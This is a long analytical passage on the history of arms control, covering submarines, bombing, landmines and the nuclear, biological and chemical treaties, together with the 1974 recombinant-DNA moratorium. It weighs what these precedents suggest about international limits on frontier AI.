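Some of the governments that refrained from using gas could not keep to their rules on submarines. The law of naval war allowed a warship to sink an enemy merchant ship only after warning it and getting the crew to safety. The rule was clear, but submarines could not follow it because they were easy targets on the surface, even for lightly armed merchant ships, and had no room for a captured crew.

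British policy made compliance harder still. Britain began arming its merchant ships in 1913 and told Parliament that the guns were purely defensive. It then allowed captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile. German submarines mostly obeyed the law in the first months of the First World War. In February 1915, in response to a British blockade, Germany declared the waters around the British Isles a war zone where it might sink merchant ships without warning. That May a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing more than 1,000 people. Germany showed some restraint for a while after American protests, but abandoned it completely in January 1917.

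Governments nonetheless wrote the same rule into treaties in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain entered the Second World War, Hitler ordered German submarines to obey the rule, but within weeks he was allowing exceptions. By then even an unarmed merchant ship could radio a submarine's position to the navy. The US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Submarines could at least have followed a rule that allowed them to attack only warships, but states never adopted one.

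Limits on bombing from the air failed for other reasons. In 1899 states banned dropping explosives from balloons for five years. By the time they renewed the ban in 1907, the aeroplane had been invented, and Crootof records that France, Italy, Japan, Spain and Russia did not ratify the new version. A separate 1907 rule forbade bombarding "undefended" towns.

When war began in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal to spare civilians. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences. Poland could retaliate with only a single air raid on Germany, against a factory. Hitler was much more careful with Britain, which had a large bomber force. He told his air force to attack only military targets there and reserved any decision on terror bombing for himself.

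This restraint broke down gradually. Britain at first attacked only ships. After Germany bombed Rotterdam, Britain began bombing oil, rail and other industrial targets in German cities, but its bombs were so inaccurate that they fell all over those cities. On 24 August 1940, several German crews got lost at night and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and Hitler began the Blitz, the long bombing campaign against London.

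Both sides had wanted to limit the bombing of civilians, and both feared retaliation, as they did with gas. But cities contained both military and civilian targets, and a tired navigator could hit the wrong one without knowing. Reciprocity then made matters worse, because each side treated the other's latest raid as a deliberate violation that it had to answer.

The bombing also counts against the view that states give up only useless weapons. According to Scharre and Lamberth, terror bombing was largely ineffective, and civilian morale did not break in either country. Military planners had expected morale to break. Hugh Trenchard, head of Britain's Royal Air Force between the wars, had claimed, apparently on no evidence, that bombing's effect on morale was 20 times its material effect. Whether a limit holds can therefore depend more on a government's beliefs about a weapon than on the weapon's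 actual effectiveness.

### Blinding lasers

The 1995 ban on blinding lasers avoided most of these problems. It is a protocol to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties decide by consensus, and it forbids lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. Because it defines the weapon by its purpose rather than its power, it has not gone out of date as lasers have improved. The 1899 declaration on gas was flawed because it named one way of delivering the gas.

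Armies also kept dazzlers, which impair vision temporarily. American troops used them in 2006 on drivers who ignored warnings at Iraqi checkpoints. The ban also allows blindness as a side effect of lasers aimed at enemy optical equipment. Watts cites reports that the US Army had at least ten laser systems in development when states negotiated the protocol, but these seem to have been mainly for disabling sensors, and no army had yet fielded a laser for blinding people. The case is good evidence that a narrow ban can work when states agree to it before any army fields the weapon, but it is weak evidence about weapons that armies depend on.

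### Battleships by quota

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the relative size of the British, American, Japanese, French and Italian fleets, without banning any weapon, to save the five countries from an expensive arms race. It limited the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers to 525,000 each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy, a ratio of 5:5:3:1.67:1.67. Scharre and Lamberth give the last two figures as 1.75. Aircraft carriers had separate limits.

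Conditions favoured the treaty. Only five governments had to agree, and it needed no inspectors, presumably because a battleship in a dockyard was impossible to hide. The five failed to extend the limits to smaller warships in 1927 but succeeded in 1930. Japan, which had long resented its share, walked out of the conference that met in 1935 to renew the treaties. They expired at the end of 1936, about three years before the Second World War began. Britain, France and the United States signed a replacement with an "escalator clause", which raised the limits if Japan stayed out.

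The naval treaty had few parties and covered ships that were easy to see, but it failed because it held one country to a lower rank than that country would accept. Scharre and Lamberth class the treaty as "short lived", which is fair for an agreement meant to last, but its limits held for 14 years. People who want a temporary halt to a technology could reasonably call that a success.

### Landmines and the return of a threat

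Countries have tried both kinds of limit on landmines. A 1980 protocol to the CCW let armies keep using mines but forbade them near towns, unless the minefield was close to a military target or had fences or signs to warn civilians. Many armies ignored the rules, and some laid mines deliberately to hurt civilians. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines were in the ground in 68 countries.

Campaigners then pressed for a complete ban. Only 14 governments supported one at a CCW conference in 1995, far short of a consensus, so Canada invited willing states to negotiate elsewhere. In 1997, 122 of them signed the Mine Ban Treaty, which forbids making, stockpiling, transferring or using anti-personnel mines. By 2022 the treaty had 164 members, and states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million stockpiled mines since signing it. The United States, Russia and China never joined.

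Scharre and Lamberth warned in 2022 that the Mine Ban Treaty might weaken. Many members had joined in the calm after the Cold War, when giving up mines was a small sacrifice, and Finland and Ukraine had both suggested in 2014 that they might leave. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and its forces used at least seven types of anti-personnel mine. The invasion made mines look valuable again to Russia's neighbours.

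On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal. They said the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had increased significantly and their forces needed more freedom in choosing how to defend the region. They also promised to keep protecting civilians under the laws of war. Finland announced on 1 April that it would also leave, citing the threat from Russia. The treaty requires six months' notice. The Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

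The five countries did not violate the treaty by leaving, since it allows withdrawal. They had changed their estimate of the mines' military value, though the mines themselves were much the same as before. In 1907, by contrast, states had been tempted by better technology. Reciprocity gave the five no reason to stay, because the neighbour they feared had never accepted the ban. The treaty still binds most of the world, but it lost members along the border where they thought a war most likely.

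### Counting the cases

Scharre and Lamberth end their study with a list of 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Indian rules on poisoned arrows to this century's nuclear treaties, and judge how each turned out. The list can serve as a rough test of their view that complete bans do better than rules allowing some uses.

Sorting the entries takes some judgement. A complete ban here means one that forbids the parties it binds from using a weapon at all, or from making or having it. The paper labels only three entries as rules on use: those on submarines, on landmines under the 1980 protocol, and on incendiary weapons. The 1907 rule on bombing undefended cities is labelled "banned use", but it belongs with these three because it left armies free to bomb anything else. The remaining 17 entries limit numbers, tests, places, deployment, ownership or spread.

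| Kind of limit | Held wholly or mostly | Some or mixed success | Held for a time, then ended | Failed | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | 15 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 23 |
| Rule on use | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Other limit | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 |

Of the 20 complete bans with a known result, 15 held wholly or mostly, while none of the four rules on use did. The other limits also held fairly well, even though some had very complicated terms. Lamberth and Scharre explain that the Cold War missile treaties needed only two parties and applied in peacetime, so nobody had to interpret complicated terms during a battle.

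The gap in success between bans and rules on use is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons. One is that the authors decided for themselves what counted as success. An 1868 declaration forbade explosive or inflammable projectiles lighter than 400 grams. Armies now routinely fire grenades and tracer rounds below that weight, yet the authors record the declaration as "adhered to in spirit". They also count the ban on expanding bullets as a success, whereas Lena Trabucco's essay for the Hoover Institution uses it to show how fragile such law is when enforcement is weak. And they judged the Mine Ban Treaty "generally successful" three years before members began to leave.

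A different measure of success would change the results. Crootof asks whether to count the states that join a ban, the states that join and make or use the weapon, the record of compliance, or every use by anyone. The ban on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, does well if one counts only its members, none of which had used them by 2022, but badly if one also counts Syria, Saudi Arabia and Russia, which had all used them since states agreed to the ban.

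Three entries arguably should not be counted. The Japanese firearms controls appear as a success lasting about 250 years, although villagers kept thousands of guns. The crossbow ban may have been about gambling, and the proposed bans on submarines never came into force. Dropping all three leaves 14 successes among 17 complete bans, a slightly higher success rate than before, so the result doesn't depend on them. But the successes are not independent. Five of the original 15 concern poison, gas or germs, and these may all reflect a single taboo, since Scharre and Lamberth themselves trace the modern bans to an ancient horror of poison.

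The most serious problem is that states chose which kind of limit each weapon would get. They were willing to ban weapons they could do without, such as bullets that leave glass in the body. In the First World War, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet unilaterally after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with one. When states refused to give a weapon up, they settled for rules on its use. Governments wrote treaties on how submarines should be used only after proposals to ban them had failed in 1899 and again in 1921–22. The tally therefore partly reflects how much armies needed each weapon, and it cannot support Scharre and Lamberth's suggestion that outright bans on submarines and aircraft might have held.

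Landmines allow a fairer comparison, because states tried both regulating and banning them. The 1980 rules failed, and the 1997 ban did much better, at least until 2025, though it bound only the states that chose to join. *The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a Yale Law Journal article, draws on the stricter landmine rules that CCW members adopted in 1996 and reaches the opposite conclusion from the tally. It argues that countries such as the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with regulation than with a ban, and that the better approach is whichever reduces human suffering more. Scharre and Lamberth's list has no separate entry for the 1996 rules, and its verdicts do not measure how many people each limit spared.

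## Nuclear, biological and chemical treaties as models for AI

Landmines have no civilian use, so states could ban them outright. Uranium, microbes and industrial chemicals are dual-use, and governments wanted to keep the electricity, vaccines and plastics that come from them. The treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons therefore had to forbid some work with these materials and permit the rest, as a limit on AI would also have to do.

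### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. In the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, American officials and scientists proposed an international body that would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. The financier Bernard Baruch took a version of the idea to the United Nations that June. Under his plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. No great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and the talks failed.

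Hatz reports two explanations for the Baruch Plan's failure. Zaidi and Dafoe blame Cold War hostility, countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and manoeuvring within American politics. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The order of the steps gave the Soviets good reason to think so. They would have had to stop their own programme and admit foreign inspectors while the United States still had bombs, and the Americans would have known how to make more even after giving them up.

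The United States did little to reassure other countries in 1946. According to Vermeer, that year's Atomic Energy Act gave a government commission ownership of all fissionable material and banned sharing information with other countries, even on industrial uses. President Truman thought Americans should be "trustees of this new force". The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949.

Boudreaux and colleagues draw the lesson that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead in AI. That seems right, although a fairer plan than Baruch's might also have failed in 1946, because the Soviet bomb programme was already under way.

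### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Creating an international nuclear authority took another decade. President Eisenhower proposed one in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its job was to spread civilian nuclear technology while checking that nobody turned it into weapons. The historian Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to draw attention away from the military atom and to shape the new world order. Several people involved thought they could not stop the bomb from spreading anyway. According to Vermeer, Atoms for Peace probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced much of the system that later restrained that spread.

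The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides countries into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had already tested nuclear weapons, so they could keep them for the time being in return for promising to negotiate disarmament. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA verify this, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the superpowers could agree on this only once each could destroy the other, because both then gained from keeping the number of nuclear states small.

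The IAEA's checks, called safeguards, work like an audit. A country reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and compare the results with the country's books. They aim to notice if a "significant quantity" goes missing. The IAEA defines this as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. For plutonium the figure is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium, at least 20 per cent of which is the isotope uranium-235, it is 25 kilograms of that isotope. For less enriched uranium, the usual fuel of nuclear power stations, it is 75 kilograms of the isotope, because a bomb maker would have to enrich the uranium further.

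Critics think these figures are far too high. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an argument from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, that the agency should cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by a factor of about eight, which would bring plutonium down to one kilogram. If the critics are right, a country could divert enough for several bombs before it reached the amount inspectors are looking for.

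Even with the present figures, the audit has to be extremely accurate. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026) counts about 160 tonnes of separated plutonium under safeguards or other monitoring. This is 20,000 significant quantities, so a 1 per cent error across the whole stock would hide enough plutonium for 200 bombs.

An audit can also miss anything a country does not declare. Iraq, a member of the treaty, ran a secret bomb programme in the 1980s that inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then drew up an additional agreement that gives its inspectors wider access, but countries can choose whether to sign it. The agency does not guard nuclear material itself and, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics*, has no legal authority over how countries protect theirs from theft.

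Nuclear safeguards are least thorough in the countries with the most weapons. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the five recognised nuclear powers volunteer selected facilities for inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan accept checks only on particular items and sites.

Nine countries now have nuclear weapons: the five recognised powers, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built some and dismantled them. Nine is well below the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. SIPRI counts American promises to defend allies as one of the foundations of the nuclear order, alongside nonproliferation and limits on the superpowers' arsenals. Some countries did not acquire nuclear weapons partly because an ally's weapons protected them. In 2025, as American promises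 became less credible, several European governments, including Germany's, showed interest in sharing French or British nuclear weapons.

The treaty is under strain in other ways. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities in the name of nonproliferation, and the war ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring there. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) calls this a blow to the treaty's "grand bargain", under which other countries go without nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers move towards disarmament.

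### The end of New START

New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and Russia. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Two days later, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

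No such talks followed. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the central limits while they worked out a new agreement. U.S. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called instead for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen, China. They declared that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no negotiations on arms reduction. The Arms Control Association points out that the same three countries, with Britain and France, made a stronger statement in 2022 and have held a formal dialogue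 on nuclear matters since 2010 without tangible results.

China has consistently refused to join the United States and Russia in three-way cuts because, it says, its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI estimates that China has about 620 warheads and that even 1,000 by 2030 would be only about a quarter of either the American or the Russian stockpile. A cap on all three would therefore run into the problem that ended the Washington Naval Treaty. Equal limits would allow a large Chinese build-up, while unequal limits would require China to accept a lower rank, which Japan once refused to do.

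It is too early to say how New START's expiry has affected the size of arsenals. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world's usable stockpiles grew by roughly 130 warheads, to about 9,745, in the year to January 2026, but the treaty was still in force then. SIPRI expects Russia and the United States to each deploy more warheads in the coming years.

### The ban on biological weapons

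The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans possession of biological weapons. It has 190 members and no inspectors. When Britain proposed it, British officials thought verification was not technically possible. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because President Nixon's government saw little military use for them, so it had less reason to insist on checks. A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Russia and the other four permanent members each have a veto.

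The Soviet Union signed the convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It hid much of the programme in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially did civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the convention gave them no way to send inspectors, and Russia did not admit the programme until 1992.

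Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a system of inspections in the 1990s, but the convention still has none. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, give three reasons: too many parties, from governments to private companies, have a stake in biology, research skills have spread around the world, and most of the equipment is dual-use. Those obstacles are real, but the United States' rejection of the draft inspection agreement in 2001 also mattered a great deal. According to SIPRI, members spent 2025 drafting text to strengthen the convention, then failed to adopt a final report because they deadlocked over procedure.

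The convention may still have done some good, since very few governments now defend biological weapons in public. The Soviet case shows that a government can run a huge secret programme despite such a taboo.

### The ban on chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the verification system that the biological treaty lacks. Each of its 193 members must declare its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the parts of its civilian industry that handle certain chemicals. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit the declared sites and watch the weapons being destroyed. The last declared stockpile was destroyed in 2023. SIPRI calls the convention one of the most successful disarmament treaties.

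A state may keep chemical weapons that it has not declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared a chemical weapons programme and seemed to have eliminated it under OPCW supervision by 2016. OPCW investigators later proved that Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons several times since 2014.

The inspectors could establish what had happened in Syria, which nobody had been able to do for the Soviet biological weapons program at the time. But the other members tried for years to make Syria comply and failed. In 2025, a new Syrian government offered a way to end the breach by promising to help dismantle whatever remained of the chemical weapons program.

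### Telling forbidden work from permitted work

| Treaty | How it separates weapons from civilian work | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Members without weapons may use nuclear material but may not make explosives with it | The amount of uranium and plutonium, and how enriched the uranium is |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Members may keep agents only in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification | Nothing, as there are no inspectors |
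| Chemical Weapons Convention | Members may use toxic chemicals for purposes such as industry, medicine and policing, in matching types and quantities | Declared sites, listed chemicals and the amounts made |

Both the biological and the chemical convention define a weapon by its purpose. This definition covers agents invented after states signed the conventions, but an inspector cannot see a purpose. A laboratory studying anthrax may be working on a vaccine or a weapon, and much of the work uses the same equipment and cultures in either case.

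Purpose is easier to judge in chemistry because an army needs tonnes of gas, so the amount held is evidence of what it is for. The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists and sets thresholds for each. Nerve agents such as sarin have almost no peaceful use, so a country may hold only very small amounts for research, medicine or protection. Phosgene, which killed many soldiers in the First World War, is now an ingredient of common plastics, so companies may make it in bulk but must declare it. Inspectors can learn far less from amounts in biology, since someone can grow a large stock of bacteria from a tiny sample.

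The chemical convention also makes the legality of some substances depend on the setting, allowing police to use tear gas on a crowd but forbidding armies to use it as a method of warfare. In 2025 the OPCW confirmed through visits that a riot control agent was present on battlefields in Ukraine, and several governments asked Russia to explain.

Nuclear material is even easier to police. Uranium ore is fairly common, but plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce and hard to produce, and instruments can measure how enriched a uranium sample is. But a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it further for bombs. Inspectors can confirm that the plant hasn't done so yet, but they can't remove its ability to do so later.

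Across these treaties, rules about purpose have worked much better when there was something to measure. Frontier models resemble uranium in that training one depends on specialised chips, which are expensive and come from few suppliers. But they also resemble bacteria, because the finished model is a computer file and anyone who has it can copy it at almost no cost.

### How researchers use the nuclear case

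Hatz searched academic databases and the web for works mainly about AI that draw explicitly on nuclear history. The 43 that qualified fall into four problem areas.

Some studies look at the early years of nuclear technology, including the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret, which had limited success, and the Soviet spies who penetrated the American bomb project. Toby Ord concludes from the spying that AI developers should not put off safety work until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would learn the key ideas and stay close behind.

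A second group of papers is about international security. Stafford and colleagues combine models of arms races with models of patent races and find that spending on safety can increase the overall danger if it encourages developers to deploy a less mature system sooner. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power holds back from a bid for dominance because its rivals could sabotage the computing centres involved.

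The third area is international institutions, for which the IAEA is a frequent model. The fourth and newest is domestic safety, where authors borrow from the rules for nuclear power stations. For example, "affirmative safety" requires a developer to show that a system's risks are below a set level before going ahead. Hatz describes this last group as quite optimistic. It also has the least to do with arms control, since a government doesn't need a rival's consent to regulate its own companies.

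Hatz finds that the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons serves three purposes even if the two are not closely alike. It provides a vocabulary for strategy, such as deterrence and stability. It supplies warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because serious people did discuss handing the world's most dangerous technology to an international body between 1944 and 1951.

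The review makes a good case for these modest uses. But it cannot show that researchers in general find the analogy convincing, because it left out works that comment on the comparison without engaging with a nuclear case or theory. The fact that a proposal was once respectable is also weak evidence that it would work, especially since the best-known example failed.

Fujimoto and Benz, of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, argue that AI researchers should help lead the development of arms control for military AI, with nuclear policy as the model. They give three reasons for using this model: the stakes are comparable, nuclear policy has the longest record of hostile superpowers building trust through verifiable agreements, and people in AI already have intuitions about deterrence.

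Of the paper's reasons for using nuclear policy as a template, only its long record bears on whether a limit on AI would hold. High stakes explain why someone might want a limit, and familiar ideas make it easier to explain. The record is long, and the Cold War treaties did remove whole classes of missiles. But the paper also lets nuclear policy stand in for chemical and biological weapons policy, although the three treaties differ most on how to check dual-use work, which is the hardest problem for AI. Near the end, the paper uses the biological convention to warn that military AI could be even harder to verify, and that warning probably deserves more weight than the template.

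They acknowledge other differences between nuclear weapons and AI. Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, while private companies lead in AI. Nuclear weapons are physical and changed over decades, but AI is digital and may change while diplomats are still negotiating. In one case they describe, two Soviet missiles looked the same from outside but a treaty banned only one of them, so experts built a device that told them apart by the neutrons from their warheads. No instrument can yet examine an AI model and determine what it will do. They suggest limiting the compute behind military AI instead, on the untested hypothesis that compute tracks risk more closely in military systems than in general ones.

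Vermeer's comparison for the research organisation RAND is more useful for choosing a model because it covers three technologies besides nuclear. The table adapts its main criteria.

| Technology | Serious security or safety risk | Dual-use | Expensive to enter | Physical things to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
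| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The entry "No" for genetic engineering under dual-use is debatable. It reflects biotechnology policy in 1975 and treats biological weapons as a separate matter.

American export rules on encryption are a cautionary case. They slowed its spread, but the people the security agencies worried about most could still get it, and American software companies lost business to foreign competitors. The rules also encouraged products with deliberately weakened encryption. As late as 2023, researchers were still finding security holes that resulted from this, in a radio standard used by emergency services.

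A frontier model fits the nuclear row of this table while a company is training it, because training depends on expensive hardware that a government can find. Once a copy is freely available, the model fits the encryption row. The nuclear precedent is therefore strongest before a model is finished and much weaker if the model becomes freely available.

### Objections to the analogy

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences between the two technologies outweigh the similarities. Their main objections are these:

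- **AI development is diffuse.** It involves dozens of firms in many countries, while few states could ever enrich uranium on an industrial scale.
- **Private companies lead it.** In 2023 firms built 51 notable models and governments built two.
- **Models are easy to copy.** Moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border attracts attention, but little can stop an openly released model from spreading. Users can also remove its safety measures cheaply by training it further.
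- **AI is general-purpose.** A system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and no separate harmful mode exists for a treaty to ban.

Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons accept one important similarity. Advanced AI needs specialised chips, much as a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and in 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The need for these chips also weakens the critics' objection that many firms can build some kind of AI, because far fewer can afford to train a frontier model. A limit aimed only at frontier models could ignore the other firms.

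Private ownership may also be less of an obstacle than it looks. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers private industry around the world, and companies tolerate its declarations and inspections. The burden would be heavier in AI, where inspectors might see far more valuable secrets, but private ownership alone doesn't prevent a treaty from covering a technology.

The strongest objection to using these treaties as models for AI is that software can be copied. Nuclear safeguards work because an audit can show that plutonium is missing from a store, but copying a model leaves the original in place. For the same reason, a government could delete every declared copy of a forbidden model without proving that no others existed. Audits and the supervised destruction of stockpiles, probably the greatest technical achievements of the nuclear and chemical treaties, therefore don't work on software.

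Klyman and Piliero overstate the contrast on which the general-purpose objection depends. They write that nuclear technology has "hard lines between peaceful and military use", and that separating plutonium from spent fuel has no peaceful purpose. But *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2021) describes how scientists developed the process for the wartime bomb and later found civilian applications for it. Several countries have separated plutonium for use in power stations.

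Röhrlich replies more broadly that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have involved disagreements about where the line between harmful and beneficial uses lies. In her view, governments negotiated that line and chose the instruments that states would accept over the most foolproof ones. The 20 per cent threshold for highly enriched uranium, for example, was chosen for convenience. States could also negotiate a line for AI, such as an amount of compute, but it would have to be something inspectors could measure, as they can measure uranium enrichment.

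### What could transfer

Institutions built for one technology can sometimes work for a different one. A sensible test is whether the institution worked because of some property of the material it controlled. Audits of plutonium did, so if they can be applied to any part of AI, it would have to be chips.

Trading access for restraint did not depend much on the properties of nuclear material. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, and under those that aim to prevent the spread of weapons, a partner receives reactor fuel and agrees not to enrich uranium. Vermeer suggests a similar arrangement for AI, in which countries would share in the benefits without building their own research programmes. This might be easier than in the nuclear case, because a company can let foreign customers use a model over the internet without giving them the model file, and can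 cut them off if they break the terms. But customers would depend on a supplier that might cut them off for other reasons, which a large country such as China is unlikely to accept.

Rules about conduct could also work for AI, because they do not restrict the technology itself. Klyman and Piliero cite the US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea, which governed how warships behaved near one another and required warning of dangerous manoeuvres. An AI version might require countries to notify each other of serious accidents or the start of very large training runs. Such rules are useful, but they would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

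Rivals can also share safety technology. The Americans shared with the Soviet Union the idea of permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation, and each country was safer if the other's weapons had them. Jeffrey Ding's study, which Hatz summarises, found that the more complex a safety technology is, the more closely the two sides have to cooperate to share it, and the more sensitive information they risk giving away. A simple lock is easy to describe to a rival, but sharing methods for controlling a frontier model may reveal a lot about how the model works.

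Networks of experts helped prepare the ground for many nuclear agreements. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks similar networks could do so for AI but warns that AI experts have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists who worked for governments. McNamara also recommends reciprocal risk reduction, a Cold War approach in which one side takes a small step towards safety and invites the other to match it. This approach needs little trust at the start, so it suits countries not ready for a treaty, but each side must be able to see that the other has taken its step.

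## When biologists paused their own research

Treaties bind governments, but a pause in AI could also begin with the people who build it. Biologists have stopped their own experiments several times since 1974, without a treaty and usually without a law. Those pauses are the closest precedents for AI laboratories agreeing to stop.

### The moratorium of 1974

In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, joined DNA from a monkey virus to DNA from the bacterium *E. coli*, making recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. The virus carried genes that can cause tumours, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, warned that bacteria carrying the new DNA might infect staff, and Berg paused the work.

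Others moved ahead, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had given *E. coli* a working antibiotic-resistance gene. Alarmed scientists wrote to the US National Academy of Sciences, whose president asked Berg for advice. Berg convened seven colleagues in April 1974, and in July they published an open letter calling for a moratorium until an international conference could assess the dangers.

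According to Time's *Doomsday*, the request covered only experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Other gene splicing continued. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the request more broadly, as a moratorium on recombinant DNA research.

Many scientists protested the moratorium, but Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, and the National Library of Medicine both report that it was "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no breach was discovered. But academic scientists had little reason to cheat, because they gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have exposed them.

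The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975, 134 scientists, a few lawyers and 18 reporters met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had few data on the risks. Over the objections of some prominent participants, they agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched its estimated danger. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues described four levels of precaution in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

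| Risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | Staff-only access, no pipetting by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Organisms that might well cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves, air pressure below that outside, microbes that survive poorly outside the laboratory |
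| High | Organisms that might cause severe harm | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, microbes rigorously tested for their inability to spread |

A few experiments remained off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens and cloning genes for toxins.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* that rarely colonises the gut. EK2 required a strain so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to confirm the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

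Congress considered several bills and passed none. The NIH could enforce its rules without a new law because it funded the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its money. But scientists soon faced commercial pressure to move faster than the rules allowed. *Science* reported in 1977 that a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene had used a loop of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified.

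The guidelines became looser within a few years, as experience suggested the dangers were minimal. By 2004, Berg could point to hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. The guidelines have lasted half a century, with revisions. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy on all biological hazards.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics complained that the conference ignored biological warfare and the ethics of altering plants, animals and people. Berg replied that most of these possibilities were still far off. Scientists were about to do experiments that might make people ill, and a three-day meeting had to concentrate on that. The other issues could wait until they became "imminent and estimable".

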